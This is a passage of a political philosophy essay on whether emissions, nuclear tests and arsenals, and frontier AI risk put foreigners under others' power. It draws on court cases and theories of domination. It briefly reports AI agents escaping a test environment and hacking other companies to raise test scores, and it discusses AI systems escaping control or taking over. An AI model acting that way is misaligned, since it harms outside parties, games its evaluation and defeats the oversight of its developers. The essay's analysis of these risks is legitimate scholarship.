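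States owe these duties mostly to each other. Jamali (2026), in *Caution and Silence*, imagines a large emitter that fails to regulate its fossil fuel industry, so that rising seas drive people off a low-lying island in another country. The judges accepted that scientists can trace climate harm to particular states, but they didn't say whether such an emitter owes the islanders themselves anything under human rights law. They said this depends on the wording of each treaty, and didn't discuss the disagreement between the European and Inter-American courts. Jamali thinks they left room for later courts to extend states' duties through customary law. For now, an islander depends on her own government to pursue the claim.

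The political philosopher Anna Stilz explains why such harm may be very grave without amounting to rule. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (2024), she defines interference as intentionally imposing force or costs on someone to make them act on your judgement instead of their own. Economic sanctions interfere with a country in this sense because they are meant to change what its government does, but emissions don't, because the emitters aren't trying to get the islanders to do anything.

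But emissions may deprive the islanders of their territory, and with it their citizenship and political institutions. A state can therefore destroy a people's self-government without governing them. Stilz argues that rich states are violating a duty not to harm other peoples' ability to stay where they live and govern themselves. A state's right to run its own affairs doesn't include a right to do this kind of harm.

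Stilz would let an international body limit emissions, provided a qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorised it. The islanders would then have a say through their representatives because the new body would make rules for everyone, whether or not the emitters already ruled them. If something similar is right for AI, the woman in Nairobi might have a claim to a say in an institution that controls training runs, even if the runs themselves don't subject her to anyone.

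### Smith's argument that high emitters dominate low emitters

Stilz's definition of interference excludes emissions, but one state can also have power over another without interfering with it. In *Who May Geoengineer*, Smith (2021) argues that the states that emit most dominate the states that emit least. The argument is close to Pettit's theory, but it also compares the agents' power, because Smith defines domination as exercising arbitrary and superior power over another agent.

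Superior power depends on social arrangements. Slave owners are rarely stronger than their slaves, but armed overseers, property law, other slave owners and habits of obedience together give them control over their slaves' lives. Smith adds that a weak country may escape domination if it is too remote for anyone to reach.

Power is arbitrary when those who hold it don't have to answer to those under it. A benevolent dictator's power is therefore arbitrary, like the kind master's, even if she always follows the correct principles of justice.

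Smith's main example is Oceania, an imaginary island state that rising seas will destroy. Oceania emits so little that stopping altogether would make no difference, so it has nothing to offer in climate negotiations. No agreement works without the high emitters. They are also less vulnerable, so they can tolerate a weak agreement, or none, for much longer than Oceania can. They are richer too, with stronger armies and more influence in international institutions.

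If the negotiations go badly, Oceania has nowhere to appeal. Smith observes that there are no global elections or climate courts that could seriously constrain powerful states, which are restrained only by themselves and one another. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target every five years and faces no penalty for missing it. Stilz cites an estimate that the policies in force when she wrote would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100. Smith thinks that even 2°C of warming would seriously harm countries like Oceania, and that even under a much fairer agreement, powerful states would still be deciding for weak ones.

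The 2025 opinion complicates the part of Smith's claim about courts. A group of law students from the Pacific islands proposed seeking the opinion in 2019. Vanuatu took up their proposal, the Pacific Islands Forum backed it in 2022, and the UN General Assembly requested the opinion in March 2023. Some of the world's weakest states thus got the highest international court to say what the strongest must do. But nobody can force the strongest to comply, so Smith's claim needs only a small correction.

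Smith uses this argument to ask who may cool the planet artificially. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere would reflect some sunlight and could lower temperatures within months. A medium-sized country, or several small ones together, could afford it, but it would probably disrupt rainfall, especially in Africa and Asia. Rich states might say they were doing it for the sake of places like Oceania. Smith distrusts this claim because spraying would also spare those states the cost of cutting their emissions, and warns that "it compounds domination if we allow dominators to speak for the dominated".

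The warning would apply even if the rich states were right about what Oceania needed, because the islanders would again be waiting for other people to decide. Powerful states can still protect weak ones, since they can cut their own emissions without claiming to represent anybody.

### Whether the danger or the weakness does the work

Oceania is both exposed to climate change and weak, so it is hard to tell whether its exposure or its weakness puts it under the high emitters' power. The Netherlands partly separates the two, because it is exposed but less weak. Rising seas threaten much of the country, which is low-lying, but it can pay for dykes, it helps make European climate law, and other governments want things from it.

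On Smith's definition, the Dutch are in danger but not clearly dominated, at least not by states of roughly their own strength. Pettit's definition would more readily count them as dominated, since they don't control what other countries emit. The two definitions also differ on the drunk drivers speeding towards each other, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm describe as dominating each other. On Smith's definition, neither driver dominates the other, because neither has superior power.

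Oceania's own plan to spray sulphates is an even better test, because it would expose millions of Indians to failed monsoons without making Oceania answerable to them. If unaccountable exposure were enough for domination, Oceania, a sinking island, would dominate India. That seems wrong, because India could retaliate in many ways and Oceania could do very little about it. Smith accepts that the spraying would wrong innocent people, but treats it as a revolt against an unjust order, in which Oceania might force the high emitters to give it a better deal.

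So Smith's case depends mainly on unequal bargaining power. Exposure matters because it weakens Oceania's bargaining position, as hunger weakens the position of someone looking for work. A country that needs an agreement to survive will sign almost anything. Emissions come closest to rule in this kind of bargaining, because strong countries not only emit gases but also largely decide how much warming everyone will have to live with, while weak ones can only accept or reject what they are offered.

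Two people can therefore face the same danger from abroad and have different complaints. A Dutchwoman and an islander may both lose their homes to the sea and say that the emitters have harmed them, but only the islander can add that her country had no real part in settling the terms. Smith would give her country more equal power, or institutions that make the powerful answer to it, and neither requires votes in American elections.

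I think this is the right way to read the argument, but it overlooks that the islander is a person, not a state. A state's bargaining power helps its people only if they have some control over it. If Oceania discovered a huge deposit of a mineral that everyone needed, it might get better terms, but an islander whose government ignored her would be no freer.

### Many emitters, no malice and some good reasons

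The flooding of Oceania comes from billions of actions, most of them harmless on their own. No single government could save it by cutting its own emissions to zero, so it is odd to say that each government has Oceania in its power. Pettit's point about crowds applies here too: people who could harm you only by acting together don't dominate you until they can coordinate.

The UN Committee answered a version of this objection by holding that a state remains responsible for its own share. That may settle what Argentina should do about its emissions, but a state can be responsible for its share without holding a share of power over people in other countries. A better answer for Smith is that domination is easier to find in climate negotiations than in the emissions themselves. Governments of high-emitting states coordinate at climate conferences, where a few of them know they can together block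 an agreement.

Nobody emits greenhouse gases in order to drown Oceania. Smith replies that the high emitters act deliberately and know the consequences. This is enough to make them responsible, and on Pettit's account knowingly worsening someone's options can count as interference. But it doesn't show that they are directing anyone, which Stilz's definition requires. If a large emitter threatened to cut off aid unless Oceania signed a weak agreement, it would be directing Oceania, and one could object to that without mentioning emissions.

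The last objection is that some emissions are justified, since a growing share comes from people in poor countries who are trying to escape poverty. Smith agrees that the threat comes partly from people doing what they are entitled to do, and so denies that Oceania could call its geoengineering self-defence. But power can be arbitrary even when it is used for good reasons, as the benevolent dictator's is.

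Good reasons for emitting do affect the remedy, however. Someone cooking dinner for her children in Bihar shouldn't need permission from an island she has never heard of, even if the island had no voice in Indian energy policy. If foreigners could control every activity that harms them, they would have a say in practically everything people do at home. The European Court had a similar worry about farming and housing. This is a reason not to give Oceania a veto over ordinary life, but it isn't a reason to deny it more weight in negotiations about total emissions.

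### How a training run differs from a tonne of carbon

A small number of companies train frontier models, in data centres that governments can find, whereas emissions come from almost every household and farm on earth. The European Court's difficulty in tracing harm to its source is therefore much less serious for AI. A single model could conceivably cause a worldwide catastrophe, which the emissions of a single power station could not, so the people in charge of the model have a more definite power over others than any one emitter has. But this control may not last, because if a developer publishes the files needed to run a model, neither the company nor its government can recall every copy. Nor does an easily found source make it easier for the woman in Nairobi to meet the Court's main requirement, which is control over the person.

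Neither emitters nor AI developers intend harm. But emitters know that their actions will cause it, while developers know only that theirs might, and many developers spend money trying to prevent it. Developers are a little like Oceania's neighbours would be if they were drilling next to a dam that might not hold. The neighbours' uncertainty doesn't reduce their power over the people below the dam, but it makes it harder to say that they are knowingly sacrificing those people.

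Uncertainty would also make a case harder to win in court. The children who complained about Argentina could describe asthma attacks and malaria, and the UN Committee relied on this when it accepted that they had personally suffered real and significant harm. The woman in Nairobi has no comparable harm to describe, and she might not survive a catastrophe to bring a claim afterward. She could appeal to the precautionary principle, which requires states to act on plausible signs of serious and irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The Inter-American Court has endorsed this principle for environmental damage, but governments would have to agree that it covers AI and that the signs are plausible enough.

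Climate negotiations are slow, but the climate also changes slowly. Countries update their Paris targets every five years, the Portuguese case took three and a half years, and the Pacific students waited about six for their opinion. A company can finish an AI training run in months. Exposed states could follow the students' route and ask the General Assembly to request an opinion on dangerous AI, but the models that prompted the request would probably be obsolete by the time the judges gave it.

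Rich countries with high emissions can protect themselves from much of the warming they cause, but countries that build AI can't protect themselves from a system that escapes everyone's control. The American government therefore has more reason to want an agreement about AI than it has to save Oceania from warming. Its interests still differ from Kenya's, because American companies and their investors collect most of the profits if nothing goes wrong, so a risk of disaster that seems worth taking to people in California may seem much worse to people in Nairobi.

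Exposed states differ greatly in what they can withhold. The European Union can threaten to close a large market. The Netherlands is home to the main maker of the machines that print advanced chips, so it has much more leverage over AI than over the climate. On Smith's account, Europeans are therefore endangered by American AI but less clearly dominated. Kenya's position is closer to Oceania's on climate. Its signature would add little to an agreement between the United States and China to stop dangerous training runs, and refusing to buy their products would put little pressure on them if they didn't agree to stop.

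Kenya might have more influence if such an agreement existed, because companies could try to escape it by moving to a country that hadn't signed. A government with land and electricity to offer could then ask for something in return for turning them away. A poor country with a large rainforest has similar leverage in climate negotiations, since it can threaten to cut the trees down. Under the agreement, the woman in Nairobi would have a government whose cooperation the builders needed, but its bargaining power would come from its ability to increase the danger she is in.

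## Nuclear tests and arsenals as risks no one abroad can escape

An islander who loses her home to the sea can move to another country, if one will take her. Fallout from a nuclear explosion in the open air is harder to escape, because winds carry it around the world. Between 1966 and 1972, France tested nuclear weapons above Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. Like the woman in Nairobi, Australians and New Zealanders couldn't vote in the country the danger came from.

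### Fallout over Australia and New Zealand

*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), an early order of the International Court of Justice, summarises Australia's claims. Australia said that every people has a right to be free from atmospheric tests, and that the French tests interfered with ships and aircraft and polluted the high seas. It also objected that fallout had landed on its territory without its consent, taking away its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". Australia's lawyers called this right "decisional sovereignty".

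New Zealand made a similar claim about its territory but said more about harm. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973), New Zealand argued that any extra radiation may do irreparable damage, so only a benefit can justify the exposure, and New Zealanders were getting none. It also counted their anxiety as a harm in itself.

France refused to take part in the proceedings. It said the dispute concerned national defence, which it had excluded when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It also pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had reported from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout was no danger to health.

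If those advisers were right, New Zealand's argument about harm is much weaker, but Australia's argument about consent isn't, because it concerns who decides rather than how dangerous the fallout is. Someone who lets himself into your house every night without breaking anything has still made a decision that was yours to make. But Australia was asking for a veto over what entered its own territory. France could have respected that by testing somewhere the fallout wouldn't escape, and Australians would then have had no more influence over French nuclear policy than before.

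In June 1973, the judges voted eight to six that France should avoid dropping fallout on either country until the case was over. They hadn't decided whether they had jurisdiction, or whether the fallout did any harm. They needed only to find that the evidence didn't rule out damage and that the damage might be irreparable. France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests anyway.

In December 1974, the International Court of Justice ended *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) without ruling on whether the tests were legal. The French president and his ministers had announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. The judges held by nine votes to six that these announcements legally bound France, so Australia already had what it wanted and the Court had nothing left to decide.

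Australia's attorney-general had complained that France was "still reserving to itself the right" to test in the atmosphere. Pettit would recognise this worry, since people remain in someone's power even if he has decided not to use it for now. The majority answered that France's promise didn't leave it "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". The judges took the complaint about discretion seriously but treated a promise as enough to settle it, although France had chosen when to make the promise and what to leave out of it.

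Four of the dissenting judges objected in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974) that Australia had asked for a declaration that the tests were illegal. That declaration would have covered the tests of 1973 and 1974, and Australia might have used it to claim damages. The promise applied only to later years and gave Australia no such basis for a claim. It also didn't cover underground tests. New Zealand went back to the International Court of Justice over those in 1995 and again lost on a procedural point. Weeramantry, in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry*, regretted that the majority had decided a matter that concerned the whole world on such a point.

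### The Marshall Islands and the nuclear-armed states

The Marshall Islands, a country of small Pacific atolls, sued all nine nuclear-armed states in April 2014 over disarmament, not over the 67 nuclear weapons the United States had exploded there between 1946 and 1958. Its claim against Britain, *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2014), begins with the principle that people should keep their bargains. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them, and five states that had them agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Marshall Islands' government said Britain had broken its side by opposing such negotiations and modernising weapons it meant to keep indefinitely. It described the world's arsenals as a threat to the country's survival, alongside climate change.

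Six of the nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, didn't accept the Court's jurisdiction, so only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) rejected the claim against Britain because the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the case. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal obligations. But Britain wasn't there, and the statement didn't say what Britain in particular had done wrong. The majority therefore thought the Marshall Islands hadn't shown that Britain knew, or must have known, about the accusation. India and Pakistan won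 on the same ground by nine votes to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

Alvarez-Jimenez, a law lecturer in New Zealand, accuses the Court of deferring to the nuclear powers, and sees the same deference in the 1974 judgment. McNair International's *ICJ Hears Oral Submissions in Marshall Islands’ Nuclear Weapons Cases* notes that the Marshall Islands also sued the United States in an American court, which dismissed the case as unsuitable for judges to decide.

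In one part of its claim against Britain, the Marshall Islands came close to asking for a say. The treaty obliges every member to pursue disarmament negotiations, and the Marshall Islands argued that Britain was preventing most of the others from meeting that obligation, because they could hardly negotiate the end of nuclear weapons without the countries that had them. It was demanding a place in a negotiation with Britain rather than votes in British elections. It based the demand on the treaty and customary law, and didn't argue that being in range of British missiles was enough to entitle it to a place.

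During the American tests, the islanders had a much simpler complaint, because the United States was governing them under a United Nations trusteeship. In 1946 American officials moved the people of Bikini off their atoll to make room for the bombs. A government the islanders hadn't elected was both exposing them to radiation and telling them where to live. France exposed Australians to fallout but didn't govern them. The trusteeship plainly gave the islanders much more to complain about than exposure alone would have, so exposure alone doesn't amount to being ruled.

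### Power that nobody can leave

Still, fallout from the French tests is a mild example. Someone could accept everything above and argue that exposure becomes rule when it is bad enough, inescapable and irreversible:

1. States owe their people a share in political power partly because the people can't easily leave its reach.
2. Nobody can leave the reach of a global catastrophe.
3. This exposure lasts for as long as somebody keeps the means of causing one.
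4. A catastrophe leaves no later moment at which to object, so people can control the risk only beforehand.
5. People exposed to a global catastrophe from abroad are therefore in the position that entitles a state's own subjects to a democratic say.

James's account of borders seems to support this. He thinks that only people who are subject to a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely are owed a democratic say. One of his examples is a Canadian woman who travels to Colombia for an abortion while abortion is a crime there. She comes under Colombian law when she arrives, but she chose to go and can go home. A woman who has always lived in Colombia may have family and work that make leaving practically impossible. James thinks voting suits the resident because it lets people keep judging a power that keeps acting on them, whereas a visitor can consent at the border.

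The woman in Nairobi didn't choose her exposure to nuclear weapons or AI, and it has no end date. But James's conditions determine which people subject to coercion are owed a vote, and they don't imply that everything involuntary and indefinite is coercion. Similarly, if a company gives pensions only to employees with ten years' service, a neighbour who has lived next door for ten years doesn't get one. Anyone who uses James's conditions to defend the argument has to show that exposure can take the place of coercion.

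The first step is also weaker than it looks. A dictator who lets anyone emigrate still rules the people who stay, and they would still be right to want a vote. Being unable to leave would make their position worse, but it isn't what makes him their ruler.

### An asteroid and a doomsday device

The argument mixes several features together, and invented cases can separate them. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a one in a hundred chance of hitting the earth and killing everyone. The danger is inescapable and irreversible, and people live with it for years, but nobody uses it to rule them. If one country then builds the only rocket that could deflect the asteroid, everyone else depends on that country's decision. It then begins to make sense for them to ask for a say in that decision, even though the asteroid is no more dangerous than before.

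Suppose a rich man builds a device under his house that would kill everyone on earth. He threatens to set it off unless every country bans alcohol, and every country does. He is ruling people by coercion, and we don't need a new account of subjection to explain that. If the device could destroy only the nearest village, he could rule the village in the same way, even if some of the villagers could afford to leave. He is a ruler because he uses the device to tell people what to do, and its size determines only how many people he can rule.

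Now suppose he announces that the device exists and asks for nothing. Governments would still pay attention to his moods. If he complained about aircraft noise, airlines would probably soon change their routes. He would get his way without giving an order, because people would try to guess what he wanted. Even if nobody changed anything, he could start making demands at any time.

But he might instead seal the device so that he can neither fire it nor switch it off, leaving a small chance each year that it goes off by accident. That would be monstrous, and people would be right to put him in prison. Yet there would be no point in flattering him or voting on what he should do next, because he would have nothing left to decide. People might be in just as much danger from the sealed device, but he is something like a ruler only while he controls it. So in the case without demands, people are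 in his power because he can still decide what to do with the device.

Finally, suppose he publishes a telephone number and will dismantle the device as soon as anyone calls. The device might go off by accident before the first call, so people are still in danger. But they are no longer at his mercy if they know the number and can get through. If he takes calls only from governments, the woman in Nairobi depends on Kenya's government to call, and she can at least vote there.

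None of this depends on the harm being permanent. A machine that could harmlessly put everyone on earth to sleep for a day, whenever its owner chose, would give him a great deal of power over people's lives, and he could ignore their complaints. Irreversibility mainly affects when people need control, because they can only stop the end of the world in advance. The judges in the French case reasoned in a similar way about fallout when they asked France to stop testing before the case was decided. But they were protecting a right that Australia claimed it already had, and that right didn't come from the possibility of irreparable harm.

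Inescapability matters for a related reason, which is that moving away is one way to control what other people can do to you. The O'Polkas could have done this by leaving Chandler. When nobody can move away, any control people have must come from somewhere else, such as a court, a treaty or a vote. That makes having a say more valuable to the woman in Nairobi, but only if she already has reason to want to control somebody's decisions.

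### Nuclear weapons and despotism

At least for the Marshall Islands, existing nuclear arsenals resemble the device whose owner makes no demands. Britain uses its missiles to deter its enemies and doesn't ask the islanders for anything. But a British prime minister can decide to launch the missiles, and the islanders have no control over that decision.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, thinks that even the citizens of nuclear-armed countries don't control their countries' arsenals. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argues that conventional war needs the agreement of many people, including the legislators who declare it and the soldiers who could refuse to fight, while nuclear weapons let a leader kill millions with the help of very few. She concludes that these weapons are incompatible with democracy and that people should get rid of them. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, in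 *Bounding Power* (2007), also sees something despotic in them, because one person may have to decide within minutes whether to use them, and the people who would die cannot be represented at that moment. He hopes that states can restrain one another through arms control.

If they are right, giving the islanders votes in British elections would do little for them, because the person they had voted for or against would still decide alone. Inclusion is a good remedy only when the people already included control the power. On this view, the Marshall Islands asked for roughly the right thing in 2014 when it demanded negotiations to abolish the weapons.

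The word "despotic" fits one feature of the islanders' situation, because a single person repeatedly makes decisions on which other people's survival depends, without having to answer to them. It may not be the right word overall, since a despot usually runs people's lives and the British prime minister doesn't run anything in the Marshall Islands.

### One gamble or many

The developers of frontier AI can decide whether to risk a system escaping their control, though they can't end the world at will. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. The test went ahead although some of the physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three of them studied the possibility and thought it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable".

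Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company wrote that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released the model.

The physicists gambled with the lives of everyone on earth, and nobody outside the project had a chance to object. But the gamble was over within moments, and it is hard to believe that they governed the world in the meantime. We also now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, so they never had the power to end life on earth. People can still complain that the physicists gambled, because that complaint depends on what the physicists had reason to believe at the time. It is harder to maintain that everyone was in their power. Similarly, if it turned out that no AI system could ever escape its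 developers' control, the woman in Nairobi could still say that the developers had been reckless with her life, but this danger would not give her grounds to say that she had been in their power.

Häggström is mostly concerned with the gamble. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. Häggström notes that the driver at least asks them, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though Häggström is wary of relying on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

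The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström won't name a figure, but he thinks the present risk is well into double digits and that developers should have to show it is small before they release anything. He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each release. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half. Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole, so a single model with a 2% risk would use up all of it.

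A gamble can turn into standing exposure when the same people can keep repeating it. The Trinity physicists took their chance once, but an AI company can decide to take another whenever it has a new model, and can also decide how large a chance to take. Accumulating risk isn't enough on its own to put anyone in the company's power, since the risk from the sealed device accumulates too. The difference is that people choose each addition to the AI risk, and the same people will make the next choice. A company that trained a single model and then closed down would have gambled with the woman's life. But if the danger is real, she is in the power of a company that plans to train larger models every year and decides for itself when they are safe enough, for as long as it continues.

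Even so, the company has less power over her than the man with the device. He can offer to spare the world if it bans alcohol, whereas the company can't make a training run safer for Kenyans in return for their obedience. It can decide how much danger she is in, but it can't easily use that danger to control what she does.

The company's discretion could also end suddenly. Once a system had escaped, its developers, like the man who sealed his device, would have nothing useful left to decide. If the system then started giving people orders, the system, not the company, would certainly be ruling them, and a vote in the company's decisions would come too late to help them.

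People would therefore need a say before the training run. Häggström considers borrowing informed consent from medicine but finds that it doesn't fit, because almost no large project could go ahead if every person could refuse, and it wouldn't really be consent if they couldn't. This difficulty doesn't arise for the man with the telephone, since nobody loses anything when he dismantles his device, but people might lose new medicines if a single caller could stop AI development. Häggström instead wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. One of his reasons is that advanced AI would transform work and society even if it went well. That reason applies to anyone affected, whether or not they are ruled. But countries hold elections separately, so even a well-informed American electorate could approve a training run without Kenyans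 having a vote.

A power to pause would be more modest than a veto for everyone or a worldwide election. Kenya could ask an international court to halt a training run whenever the evidence didn't rule out irreparable harm, as Australia did with the French tests, and the developer would have to wait while both sides made their case. But France tested anyway, and six of the nine states that the Marshall Islands sued, including the United States and China, never came to court.

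## The race between AI developers and domination without a single dominator

Several companies are building frontier AI, each is trying to stay ahead of the others, and many of the people who work for them think that any company that slowed down by itself would fall too far behind. So nobody may control how much danger the woman in Nairobi is in, although people's choices produce all of it. If only one company were endangering her, she would at least know whom to ask to stop. The race makes it hard to say who rules her, which is a problem for anyone who thinks she is being ruled.

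### What the companies said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that their abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways of slowing the whole field, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

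The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on the test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

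A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe and outsiders to confirm that they had, not to stop altogether. He said Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

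According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of three rival AI developers publicly agreed with him within nine hours. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind.

Even if all the AI developers wanted to slow down, each had reasons not to do it alone. A company that slows down may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. A company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals also doesn't want to leave AI development to them. The third reason is competition from China. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects before those projects overtake them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was unconvinced and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

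AI developers have slowed down a little. OpenAI paused its own training after the hacking incident, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed some training too. In November, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI. Häggström thinks this is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

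### The waiver, the lawsuit and the summit

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it might prevent AI companies from slowing down together even if they all wanted to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described fears inside the companies that working together on safety would attract regulators. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws.

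On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes their subscriptions worth less. They object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety. If the plaintiffs are right, the law lets each company slow down alone, which many of the companies' employees think they can't realistically do, but forbids them from agreeing to slow down together.

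A week later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping finished a summit in Washington. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as little more than an open line between the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff. Neither account mentions any limit on how fast companies in either country may develop AI.

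### Five developers and a 9.6% risk

Some invented numbers show how little one company can do. Suppose there are five developers, each of which imposes a 2% chance of worldwide catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves a total risk of about 9.6%. The total changes as follows if the developers behave differently:

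| What the developers do | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All five continue | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| One stops | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |
| One stops and a similar rival takes its place | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| One stops and the other four hurry, so that each imposes 2.5% | 1 − 0.975⁴ | 9.6% |
| One stops and a careless rival that imposes 4% takes its place | 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.96 | 11.5% |
| One halves its own risk | 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.99 | 8.7% |
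| All five halve their risk | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |

A developer that stops therefore lowers the total risk by less than two percentage points, and may not lower it at all if a rival takes its place or the others speed up. If the rival is careless, stopping raises the risk, which is roughly why a company that believes it is careful will want to stay in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic hoped to reduce the overall risk by setting an example that other companies would copy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a leading company also makes its rivals hurry. Suppose the careful company's presence raises the risk from each of the other four from 2% to 2.5%, and they would drop back to 2% if it left. The total risk would then be 11.4% with the company in the race and 7.8% without it.

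The chances may not be independent either. If all five developers rely on the same faulty safety method, they might all fail or all succeed. The total risk would then be only 2%, but no single developer could reduce it by stopping.

Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better by racing even if it knew the others would slow down. If the leaders meant what they said in September, the situation is more hopeful, because each company would be willing to slow down if it could be sure the others would too. The companies would then mainly need a way to check on each other, which is one purpose of the evaluators. In both situations, though, no developer can reach the 4.9% by acting alone.

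### Whether domination needs a dominator

Structural domination is domination that arises from a system of relations and can't be traced to one agent's control. Some republicans deny that it exists. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), similarly requires a person or group that holds arbitrary power over someone who depends on their relationship. Lovett considers power arbitrary if no effective and publicly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it.

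On this view, we have to consider each possible dominator separately. Each of the five developers may dominate the woman in Nairobi with respect to the 2% risk it imposes, for the same reasons that Waymo may have dominated the O'Polkas. But nobody has power over the whole 9.6% risk, so nobody dominates her with respect to the combined risk.

The best argument that domination requires an agent is that it means being subject to somebody else's will. A slave has to study his master's moods and can at least ask him for reasons or beg him to stop, but a race has no will to study or appeal to. If a pattern of behaviour that nobody directs can dominate people, then perhaps a flu epidemic can too, since it spreads partly because people go to work sick. "Domination" would then mean little more than serious, preventable harm. Blaming the race also gives every chief executive the excuse that competition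 left no choice.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that people can suffer a grave injustice without anyone being in charge. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she needs a car, and after paying for it she can't afford a deposit of three months' rent. She and her children may end up homeless. The landlords and agents she deals with obey the law, and some of them are kind to her. Her situation is still more than bad luck, because the housing market that traps her is made up of many people's actions, and those people could change it together.

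Young calls this structural injustice, which she didn't always distinguish sharply from domination. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she had written that people live within structures of domination when others can determine the conditions of their action and they can't do the same in return. She added that others may determine those conditions merely through the structural consequences of their own actions.

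Later theorists have found structural domination in the labour market. Alex Gourevitch, writing about nineteenth-century American labour reformers, observes that a worker without property could leave any particular employer but had to work for someone. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that the market dominates even capitalists, because a factory owner who ignores the competition goes bankrupt. People in AI companies describe their own position in similar terms.

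We can test the two views by imagining that the developers set up a joint board. It sets the pace for all five companies, halves the risk each imposes, and answers to nobody outside the companies. The woman now faces a single agent that controls her total risk of 4.9%, so by Pettit's and Lovett's test she has gained a dominator. If the board then collapses and the race resumes, that dominator disappears and her risk rises to 9.6%. It would be very odd to tell her that she had become freer in this respect, since she had no control over the total risk either before or after the collapse.

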